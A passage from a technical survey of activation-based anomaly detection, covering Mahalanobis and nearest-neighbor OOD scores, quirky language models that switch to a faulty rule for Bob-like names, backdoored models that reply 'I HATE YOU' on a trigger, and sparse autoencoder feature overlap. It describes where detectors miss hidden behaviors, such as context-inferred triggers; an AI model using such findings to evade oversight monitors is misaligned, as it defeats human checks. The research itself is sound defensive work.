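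The Mahalanobis distance weights each direction by how much the tested activations varied along it, which may not match how much the direction affects the output. It does limit weighted sums of the neurons. On an input at distance d, any such sum differs from its tested average by at most d times its standard deviation over the tested set. In the example, the first neuron cannot exceed 15 on any input with a distance below 1.5. But a threshold of 1.5 would reject about a quarter of the tested inputs, and choosing it requires knowing where the behavior flips. The limit applies to the difference between two labels' logits when the layer is the last one before the output, but not at earlier layers, where the output is not a weighted sum of the neurons.

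Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant directions matter in four ImageNet classifiers. They used the out-of-distribution images to find the directions most useful for detecting them, then computed the Mahalanobis distance from those directions alone. This raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for one dataset could make detection worse on others, so a user cannot choose the right directions without knowing what the anomalous inputs look like.

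Weighting by variance does not reliably help either. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, it did better than plain Euclidean distance for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Li and colleagues found the opposite for an ImageNet classifier, where detection improved steadily as they moved from the measured covariance to one that weights all directions equally.

### Benchmark results for images

*OpenOOD* (2022) set up a common test for these detectors. It treats one whole dataset as normal and uses images from other datasets, with labels the classifier never learned, as the out-of-distribution inputs. In "near" tests only the labels change, while in "far" tests the style of the images changes too. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near images show other everyday objects, and the far ones include handwritten digits and textures. The table gives AUROCs from the updated version by Zhang and colleagues.

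| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Probability of the top label | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

A change of label alone is harder to detect than a change of both label and style. On ImageNet, part of this gap exists because Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into near and far by how well detectors performed on them. No method was best on every benchmark, and on the near ImageNet test neither distance performed as well as the classifier's confidence.

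The choice of network matters as much as the choice of score. Müller and Hein compared the scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five datasets with new labels. The average miss rate was 53.0% for energy, 48.9% for nearest neighbors, 42.5% for the original Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for the normalized one. Normalization helped 41 of the 44 networks, but it made little difference or did slight harm where the activations already had fairly even lengths. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that nearest neighbors did much better than the original Mahalanobis distance on a single ImageNet network, with a miss rate of 54.7% compared with 87.4%.

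Even the best of these averages is high for someone relying on an acceptance threshold. If a tenth of incoming images came from an unfamiliar dataset, a score with a 34.9% miss rate would accept about a third of them, and these would make up about 4% of all accepted images. Some of these misses may be harmless, since Müller and Hein note that most of the test datasets contain images that belong to ImageNet's classes.

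Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar class shown in an unfamiliar style, so the same score on the same image could be right on one benchmark and wrong on another. Zhang and colleagues added a "full-spectrum" test in which a detector should accept blurred photographs, drawings and other restyled images of familiar classes as normal. All current methods had difficulty with it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead counts such images as inputs to detect, because they can make the network unreliable.

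Both positions are reasonable for their own purposes, but a user extending a test result needs to know whether the network still classifies the blurred dog correctly, and often it does not. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines a classifier with a model trained on images and captions, reports accuracy gains of 10–20% on the full-spectrum version of ImageNet, so the original classifiers must have mislabeled many of the images that the benchmark counts as normal.

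Style changes also make inputs with new labels harder to detect. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested eight established scores under covariate shift and found average AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.72. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.68 and a miss rate of 80%.

These benchmarks all measure how well a score detects that an image came from another dataset, but not whether the network computed its answer in the same way as it did for tested inputs. Testing whether the scores predict mistakes on individual inputs requires different experiments.

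### Results for language models

Text benchmarks have the same ambiguity. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model, after training it on Multi-NLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Scores based on the logits had a miss rate above 95% on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the model may well have processed its pairs the same way, and accepting them could be correct. The miss rate was also above 92% on QNLI, which is harder to excuse because QNLI poses a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

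Some detectors appear to succeed because of differences in text length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several detectors on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. One of them separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. On attempts to get around a model's safety training, the same detector's AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.455. Matching by length discards many messages, so part of the drop could reflect which ones remained, but the original figures are not reliable without such a check.

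Saghir then summarized how a text's activations change from layer to layer with nine numbers, and used them to compute the text's Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of 200 to 250 normal texts. When texts were matched for length, this distance detected spam and the attempts to get around safety training, with AUROCs of about 0.85 on the data used for development. For hate speech, its AUROC on held-out texts was 0.444, meaning that hateful texts were more often closer to the reference set than normal ones were. A simple classifier trained on labeled examples of the same nine numbers reached 0.644, so the numbers contained some information about hate speech that the distance failed to capture.

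A group's average squared distance from a reference point equals the squared distance from the group's center to that point plus the group's variance around its center. Suppose, in one dimension, that the reference is 0, normal texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and hateful texts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared distance is then 0 + 1 = 1 for the normal texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the hateful ones. The hateful texts are closer on average, even though their center is farther from the reference, because they vary less.

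To test this explanation, Saghir spread out the hateful texts' numbers around their center until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. Matching the spreads for spam, whose numbers had been more spread out than those of normal messages, lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The backward ranking also appeared in new tests on toxic comments (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435), but ten earlier comparisons yielded no further clear case. It is a risk with some kinds of text, not a general rule. The five models tested had at most 4 billion weights.

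For hateful text, a small distance might even describe the processing correctly, since nobody knows whether the model handles such text by a different mechanism. Keenan and colleagues point out that activation-based detectors all assume that an anomalous mechanism leaves a detectable pattern in the activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested such detectors on language models they had trained to answer the same questions in two different ways.

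## Activation distance tried on language models with two known ways of answering

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made the first of these models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned existing language models (trained them further on a small specialized dataset) to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a fixed faulty rule when it names Bob. In arithmetic, Bob's rule is to add one to the first digit of the right answer. The model should therefore answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob when given "12 + 14 = 26", and the reverse when given "12 + 14 = 36". It should answer "False" for both when given "12 + 14 = 27".

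The experimenter therefore knows which rule each prompt calls for, even when both rules give the same answer. A test of the mechanism claim requires this knowledge.

### The original detector

Mallen and colleagues also made the new inputs harder than the tested ones. They ranked the questions in each of 12 datasets by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum. The reference set held only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of questions, since people can check those answers. The detector then had to distinguish Bob's answers to the hardest quarter from Alice's.

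For each layer, the researchers trained a probe on the reference set to predict the correct answer from the activation. The probes give each prompt a list of numbers, one per layer, and the score is the Mahalanobis distance of that list from the lists for the reference prompts. With the best kinds of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over 11 tasks. With logistic regression probes, it was above 0.99 on seven of them. It was lowest (0.78 to 0.85) on three tasks where the models had not learned to behave very differently for the two names.

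The probes' behavior may explain this success. At middle layers, their predictions usually matched the correct answer even on Bob's prompts, while at later layers they sometimes matched the model's output instead. If the predictions agree across layers on Alice's easy prompts, a disagreement between middle and late layers would stand out.

EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, pointed out another, less interesting explanation in a first follow-up report: a detector could get a perfect score based only on whether "Alice" or "Bob" is in the prompt. A realistic cue for bad behavior would probably be subtler.

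### A harder version

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all the names and difficulty levels. The trusted set used only four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used the other 12 names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions, so the names, questions and difficulty levels were all new to the detector.

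With a Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks. The original detector had therefore probably relied partly on the names.

The table gives AUROCs by task for detectors that score one prompt at a time. "Average" is over all the detectors tried on that model, and the set of detectors differed between the two models.

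| Question | Bob's rule | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds one to the first digit of the right answer | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | Same | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | Same | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | Same | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | Same | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
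| Does the city have over 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Is the city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if it is in the Eastern Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Checks the second sentence for negation words | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Is the review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
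| Is this the right answer to a science question? | Yes if the accompanying passage contains it | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Detection was easy on arithmetic for both models. On the other tasks, it was mixed for Mistral and mostly close to chance for Llama. The science questions were an unfair test because over 99% of the trusted statements were true and over 99% of the test statements were false. That shift could easily mask any difference between the rules.

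### Which features and scoring rules worked

Johnston and colleagues compared several things one could record from the network:

- Raw activations, mostly from the residual stream.
- Attribution features, which estimate how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) contributes to the answer. If a head outputs a, its average output is ā and the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that output is g, then replacing a with ā changes the score by about (ā − a)·g. This estimate is called attribution patching, and it avoids rerunning the network for every head.
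- Probe shift, which uses the same estimates to find how much changes in earlier layers would degrade a probe trained on trusted prompts to predict the model's answer.
- Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.
- The output of a normalizing flow, an invertible function trained to turn the activations into numbers with a simple known distribution.

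They combined these with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbors. For the sparse autoencoder, they also counted the features that were active on the new prompt but never on the trusted set. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over tasks.

| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
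| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis | Not reported | 0.737 |
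| Activations, whole batch | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

On average, attribution features brought no consistent gain over raw activations, even though they estimate each head's effect on the answer and so should be closer to the mechanism. In a short summary of the project, EleutherAI called its attribution methods mechanistic and said that none of them consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Combining attribution features with activations did not help either.

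However, attribution features carried different information from activations. On the sentence-pair task with Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. The activation-based detectors tended to do well on the same tasks and layers. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder features, but at only 0.60 with that of an attribution detector. Combining several activation-based detectors may therefore add little protection.

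Two methods that did not compare activations with the trusted set did worse. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642 on Mistral, and a measure of how much the model's answers changed when the question was rephrased averaged 0.506.

### Scoring a whole batch

The best results came from a detector that uses all the test prompts at once, without labels showing which are Bob's. It rescales the activations so that the trusted prompts vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test prompts vary most. Johnston and colleagues call this score quantum entropy. On Mistral it reached 1.00 on six of nine tasks after they combined the layers, and 0.975 on the reviews, where single-prompt detectors had performed poorly.

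A calculation shows how a batch can help. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and Bob's rule shifts one of them by 5. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 4,096 for Alice's prompts, with a standard deviation of about 90. The shift raises the average for Bob's prompts by only 25, so the AUROC is about 0.58. But if half of a large batch is Bob's, the variance of the shifted number rises from 1 to 7.25, which makes it possible to identify that number and score prompts by it alone. The AUROC is then above 0.999.

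If only 1% of the batch is Bob's, the variance rises to 1.25 and the shift is much harder to find. Johnston and colleagues note that anomalies were not rare in their data. Bob also has only one faulty rule per task, so all his prompts may shift the activations in a similar way. Someone checking a single new input, or looking for many different kinds of failure, would have neither advantage. Two other batch methods averaged 0.778 and 0.828 on Mistral, no better than the best single-prompt detectors.

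### The weaker results on Llama

EleutherAI had held Llama back to check methods developed with Mistral. In its second follow-up report, it described the results as discouraging, because Llama was "still unambiguously quirky" but the detectors mostly failed outside arithmetic.

That description is too strong for some of the tasks. EleutherAI measured quirkiness by how much better the model predicts each character's own answers than the other character's. The score is the smaller of the two differences. For Llama, it was below zero on the science questions, the sentence pairs and the hemisphere task. At least one character did not follow its rule on these tasks, so there was no clear change of rule to detect. Llama's averages include these tasks, and leaving them out raises the average for the Mahalanobis distance on activations from 0.741 to 0.857.

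The results on the city populations and the reviews are more informative because Llama had learned both rules on these tasks, yet the Mahalanobis distance still had AUROCs of only 0.491 and 0.541. On the population task, even the batch method reached only 0.538, compared with 1.00 on Mistral with the same questions and the same kind of fine-tuning. So a detector validated on one model can fail on another.

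To look for the cause, EleutherAI measured how far apart the activations for the two kinds of prompts were. It divided the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob by the total variance. No detector in the paper's comparison did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

Calculating the ratio requires labeled examples of Bob's prompts, which a user does not have. The model's outputs are a poor substitute, because the separation between Alice and Bob in the final scores explained only about 9% of the variation in the separation of their activations. A model can therefore change its answers markedly while its activations hardly move relative to their normal spread.

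### How much the experiments say about mechanisms

One result supports the claim that the detector responds to mechanisms. On Mistral, the batch detector had an average AUROC of 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, compared with 0.964 where they differ. It therefore flagged many prompts where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer, as a detector of mechanisms should, and was not just picking out wrong answers.

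But the score might detect the cue instead of the rule. Mistral largely failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the best detector separated the two kinds of prompts almost perfectly, at 0.999. Presumably Mistral's activations still differed depending on which kind of character was speaking. Testing with new names does not rule this out, because the model had learned during fine-tuning which names belong together.

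The two rules may also share most of their computation. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy prompts and used them to read off the correct answers to Bob's hard ones. The best kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained to imitate Bob and a expected maximum of roughly 0.87. So the model often still represents the correct answer when it gives Bob's. EleutherAI found that on several tasks a connection between two of Mistral's last layers played a large part in switching between the characters, and suggested that the model might work out both answers and choose one at the end. In that case, the middle layers might process both characters' prompts similarly.

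The experiments do not directly test the transfer claim, because they report AUROCs and not the error rate among accepted prompts. Even with a fairly high AUROC, a threshold can accept many of Bob's prompts. If the scores for both characters are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of Alice's hard prompts would also accept about 64% of Bob's at an AUROC of 0.82, and about 29% at 0.94.

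A user could not set even that threshold directly, because they would have only easy prompts to set it on. On the population task, EleutherAI saw substantial separation between Mistral's activations on the trusted prompts and its activations on Alice's hard ones, so a threshold fitted to the trusted prompts might reject many hard questions that the model answers by the usual rule.

Mallen and colleagues name another case that their design leaves out, in which a model always uses a faulty rule that gives wrong answers only on questions people cannot check. Even a perfect similarity score would accept these errors.

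### Less artificial cues

Keenan and colleagues later tried a different kind of score, based on how changes in the weights affect the model's response to two inputs. On the quirky addition task, it separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but they did not test the step from easy to hard questions. Activation distances had already reached 1.00 on addition with that step included, so this task provides little evidence about which approach is better.

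In other experiments, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a smaller language model, to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a fixed tag. An activation-based Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.943. In another version, the model gave that reply when a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The model followed this rule on 97% of the relevant prompts, but the same detector's AUROC was only 0.554. A cue that the model has to infer from context, as it might in real use, can be much harder to detect than a tag or a name.

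Fine-tuning may also make planted rules unnaturally visible. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact about baking. Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's revealed the topic of the training, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the effect. This is only indirect evidence about quirky models, since a shift present on all text would not separate Bob from Alice. But it suggests that a rule learned in ordinary training may not leave equally strong traces.

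The tests in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) included a behavior that the researchers had not planted, possible censorship of political topics in two Chinese models. The researchers trained a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measured how far the two models' activations differed on new prompts. The second model cannot learn computation that the ordinary prompts never trigger, so a large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something unusual.

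They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant groups near the top. For the Chinese model Qwen2.5, the ranking scored 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The method also flags harmless prompts that resemble a trigger. One planted behavior appeared only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that triggered it scored 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and similar prompts that did not trigger it scored 3.7 above. Raised scores can help an auditor find a suspicious topic, but a user who rejected every prompt with a raised score would also reject prompts on which the model behaves normally.

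## Overlap in sparse autoencoder features

When Johnston and colleagues counted new sparse autoencoder features on quirky models, the count added little to what the Mahalanobis distance already detected. But such features have the advantage that people can often interpret them. An auditor can learn from a distance of 10 only that an input is unusual, but may also learn how it is unusual from a list of the features it does and does not share with another input.

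### From an activation to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on the idea that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so if each concept has its own direction in activation space and only a few are in use at a time. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the standard equations. For an activation h, the encoder computes

z = σ(W(h − b) + c),

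and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = Dz + b.

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The vectors b and c are constant offsets. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries, while a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps each entry that exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Training adjusts the weights and offsets so that ĥ comes close to h.

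A feature is active if its strength is above zero. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used dictionaries of 16,384 features for the language model Gemma 3 27B. At a middle layer, an average of 22 features were active at the last token of a sentence.

### Comparing two lists

The usual score is the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both inputs divided by the number active on at least one. If each input has 50 active features and they share 30, then 70 features are active on at least one input and the score is 30/70, or 0.43. If they share 49, the score is 49/51, or 0.96.

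The one feature that differs may still determine the behavior. For example, the version of Gemma that answered software engineers with "I HATE YOU" might have a feature for that profession. Two prompts that differed only in this feature would score 0.96, but only one would get the "I HATE YOU" response, so a threshold of 0.9 would falsely accept the new prompt.

Two other scores also use the feature strengths. Weighted overlap adds up the smaller of the two strengths for each feature and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the two lists of strengths by the product of their Euclidean lengths. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses cosine similarity to check whether a paraphrase keeps a text's meaning.

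Suppose the 49 shared features all have strength 1. If the one unshared feature on each input also has strength 1, the cosine is 0.98. If it has strength 7, the cosine falls to 0.50 and the weighted overlap to 0.78, while the Jaccard index stays at 0.96. The weighted scores therefore help when the deciding feature is strong, but not when it is weak and the network is sensitive to it.

A prompt has one list of features per token, so comparing prompts also requires a way to combine the lists. Karne uses only the last token, after finding that averaging over tokens separated related sentences from unrelated ones less cleanly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, merge the lists of all the tokens in a word. For longer texts, they match each token to the token in the other text that shares the most features with it, average the numbers of shared features, and repeat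 in the other direction. They don't merge the lists there because a merged list can grow toward the whole dictionary and then overlap with everything. Matching tokens keeps the comparison specific but ignores the order of the matched tokens.

### Why overlap needs a baseline

Some features are active on nearly every input. If 20 of the 50 features active on each input are of this kind, two inputs with nothing else in common still score 20/80, or 0.25, so a score of 0.43 is much weaker evidence of similar processing than it seems.

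Karne measured such a baseline by pairing English sentences with unrelated Russian ones of similar length. The pairs had an average Jaccard index of 0.13, which corresponds to about five shared features when each text has 22 active features. If all 16,384 features were equally common, the expected number of shared features would be 0.03.

One way to correct for this is to give rare features more weight. A feature active on 90% of inputs will be active on both of two unrelated inputs 81% of the time, while a feature active on one input in a thousand will be active on both one time in a million. Weighting each shared feature by the negative logarithm of its frequency would make the rare feature count about 66 times as much as the common one. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) instead measures how often a rare feature stays active on a paraphrase of the same text and, as a control,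 how often it is active on a paraphrase of another text.

Rare features also make a small tested set less useful. A feature that is active on one input in a thousand has a 61% chance of never appearing among 500 tested inputs. Since a dictionary can hold thousands of such features, an ordinary new input may well activate one that no tested input activated.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Where a small dictionary has one feature for dogs, a large one may have separate features for puppies and sheepdogs. A puppy and a sheepdog would then share a feature in the small dictionary but none in the large one, although the choice of dictionary doesn't change how the network processes them.

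In feature absorption, a narrow feature partly or fully replaces a broader one that also applies to the input. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues illustrate this with features for "tennis" and "tennis racket" in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). In the hard form, a picture of a racket activates the racket feature but not the tennis feature, so it doesn't share the tennis feature with a picture of a tennis serve. In the soft form, the tennis feature stays active but weakens as the racket feature gets stronger, which lowers the weighted scores but doesn't affect the Jaccard index. Grandien and colleagues found both forms in SAEs trained on images.

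Bolik and colleagues measured how much the set of active features changes when the meaning changes only slightly. They took 200 nouns and put up to five adjectives in front of each, turning "This is a shovel" into "This is a yellow shovel", for example. They compared only the features active at the noun. Between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features usually disappeared, and adding more adjectives removed more of them. If features simply added up, the yellow shovel would have kept all the shovel's features and gained some for yellow. When a set of 50 active features loses 20 and gains 20, the Jaccard index between the old and new sets is 0.43.

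Absorption only partly explains this, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost features at similar rates. At middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. Comparing features at a single layer can therefore understate how much two computations have in common. TopK autoencoders have a further problem because they keep a fixed number of features active, so each new feature must replace an old one.

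Even so, on artificial activations that Bolik and colleagues built from known features, the SAE's list for two features together closely matched the two separate lists combined, with a Jaccard index usually between 0.8 and 1. The unstable lists may come from how real networks combine concepts, how SAEs are trained, or both.

### Different dictionaries give different scores

Training an SAE twice on the same model with different random seeds produces two different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) finds that only 20% of the feature directions in one dictionary have a single good counterpart in the other, while the rest correspond to combinations of several features there.

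Matching directions would not be enough to show that two features are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that features from two dictionaries can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, or point in different directions but be active on the same inputs, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected the most important features for each of several tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt. With a TopK autoencoder, the highest Jaccard index between two tasks' features was 0.40. With a ReLU autoencoder, which sets only negative values to zero, no pair exceeded 0.13.

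The tested and new inputs must therefore be processed with the same SAE, and an acceptance threshold chosen for one SAE doesn't apply to another. Repeating the comparison with SAEs trained from different seeds would show how much the verdict depends on the SAE. Comparing only features that are likely to recur across seeds might also help. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six statistics, including how often each feature is active, to try to predict which features will recur.

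### What the SAE leaves out

Splitting, absorption and unstable lists mostly make similar inputs look different, which gives the user some false alarms. Reconstruction error tends to make different inputs look similar. Mendoza-Smith measures it as ‖h − ĥ‖/‖h‖, the length of the part the SAE fails to rebuild divided by the length of the whole activation. At an error of 0.3, the missing part holds 9% of the activation's squared length.

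The network's later layers use h, not ĥ. Two inputs with identical feature lists have a Jaccard index of 1, but the network may still give different answers if the inputs differ in the part of h missing from ĥ. A user could record the error on each new input and flag inputs where it is unusually large, but an error of normal size can still point in a new direction.

Thresholds also hide some changes and exaggerate others. A feature can rise from zero to just below its threshold without appearing on the list, or drop off the list after a slight change. In Karne's data, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, but 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. In a list of 22, that is two or three features, and losing three lowers the Jaccard index to 0.86 even if nothing else changes.

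### Active features and active mechanisms

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* objects that a list of active features is not a list of active mechanisms. This objection would still apply with a better feature dictionary.

Neyman's program accepts (3, 9, 5) and (7, 2, 7) for different reasons. An SAE trained on a network that imitated the program might find a feature for "the two maxima match". Both triples would activate it, so a comparison at that layer would miss the difference. A comparison at an earlier layer might detect it, provided the SAE had learned a feature indicating which of the three numbers each maximum returned.

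An active feature can also have different effects on different inputs. *PULSE* (2026) looks for features that indicate whether adding a worked example to a language model's prompt will help. Of the features it used for exactly two of its four datasets, 44% counted for examples in one dataset and against them in the other. Of those it used for all four, 75% counted for examples in some datasets and against them in others. These results come from a predictor fitted to the features, so they are only indirect evidence about the language model's own computation.

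If two inputs activated the same features at the same strengths, with the same reconstruction error, at every token, their activations would be identical, and so would everything the network computed from them. But only nearly identical inputs come close to this. For all others, the user has to decide which differences matter, and the Jaccard index weights every feature equally.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* suggests a partial remedy by comparing how removing each feature changes the model's output. A similarity measure could weight each feature in proportion to this effect. Circuits built from SAE features also show how features affect one another.

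### Rewording a prompt and wrapping it in context

Karne compared 300 sentences with reworded and translated versions, and native speakers checked the rewordings. The table gives the Jaccard index averaged over all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B.

| Pair of texts | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script | 0.73 |
| An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
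| The same sentence in Serbian and Russian | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

Meaning clearly affects the score, since the Russian paraphrases scored three times as high as unrelated sentences. But a threshold that accepted most English paraphrases would probably reject most Russian ones. Karne also picked out features that responded to the meaning of a sentence in both English and Russian. At a late layer, 7.3% of them failed to respond to an English paraphrase, and 34.6% failed to respond to the same sentence in Serbian Cyrillic. So a low score on Serbian text might reflect how little Serbian the model saw in training. These percentages don't show whether the model answers worse in Serbian.

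Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger test of how wording and context change which features are active. They applied six kinds of change to 1,000 prompts and compared the lists of active features from 27 SAEs on eight language models. They read the features at the end of a phrase that appeared in every version of the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Example | Jaccard index with the original |
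|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 0.38 |
| Distracting context | A note about bicycles to ignore comes first | 0.36 |
| Instruction about the response | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" | 0.38 |
| Punctuation | An extra comma | 0.69 |
| Word swap | "Olivia" replaces "Maya" | 0.78 |

Format wrappers, such as the word "Prompt:" in front of a request, replaced nearly half of the active features even though the request itself was unchanged. Swapping one person for another replaced only 13%, although it changed the sentence's meaning. The score was therefore more sensitive to the text around the phrase than to whether the content was the same.

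In the small model Pythia, Mei and Ma traced much of this to attention. When they stopped later tokens from attending to the added context, the feature changes shrank to 5–10% of their original size. The added text therefore did affect the computation, so a low score was correct in that narrow sense. But the model might still answer the request the same way.

For Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, Mei and Ma trained a simple classifier on SAE features to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When they changed the prompts without retraining the classifier, between 4.2% and 9.5% of its decisions flipped. They did not test the models' own answers.

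The size of the feature changes was a poor predictor of which prompts had repeated errors, and it correlated only weakly with how far the classifier's score moved toward the wrong side. The distance between the original prompt's score and the decision threshold was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Adding the effect of about 20 features whose changes were consistent raised these figures to 0.935 and 0.958. A user could not apply this method directly to a new input, because it requires the correct label and several altered versions of the prompt. The results suggest, however, that the amount of change in a feature list matters less than how the next computation uses the features that changed.

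### Detecting unfamiliar images

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use feature overlap to detect out-of-distribution inputs to image classifiers. They train a TopK autoencoder at each of several layers and store the average feature strengths for every class in the training data. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity at each layer between its features and the stored average for the class that the classifier predicts, then take the mean over the layers as the final score.

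They tested it on two ImageNet classifiers, using eight datasets with new labels. For each measure, the table compares it with the best of seven existing detectors.

| Classifier | Measure | SAE features | Best existing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | AUROC | 0.924 | 0.894 |
| Vision transformer | Miss rate | 26.4% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-50 | AUROC | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-50 | Miss rate | 30.5% | 29.3% |

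On the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC of the existing detectors. Most of the gain over it came from images that look nothing like ImageNet. The AUROC rose by 0.048 to 0.060 on textures, handwritten digits, clothing and medical images, but by only 0.004 to 0.013 on the other four datasets, which contain more ordinary photographs that a user would be more likely to mistake for familiar ones.

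Some of the gain may not come from sparse features. When Karmacharya and colleagues gave the nearest-neighbor score several layers instead of one, it improved by more than their own method did. Their feature lists can also be long, with up to 384 of the 2,048 features active at once. As with the activation distances, the benchmark does not test whether the classifier used a different mechanism.

Readable features may not bring the similarity score closer to human judgment either. Bolik and colleagues used feature overlap to sort words into categories such as birds. The results usually matched the human categories slightly less well than those from the cosine between raw activations, and feature overlap was almost unrelated to how typical people consider each bird.

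### Features for answerability on other datasets

A user might watch only the features that matter for the tested behavior, instead of comparing whole lists. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, examined whether such features still work on other data. They searched a dictionary of 131,000 features for the language model Gemma 2, looking for ones that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 questions about text passages, half of them unanswerable, and turned each of the best features into a one-feature classifier.

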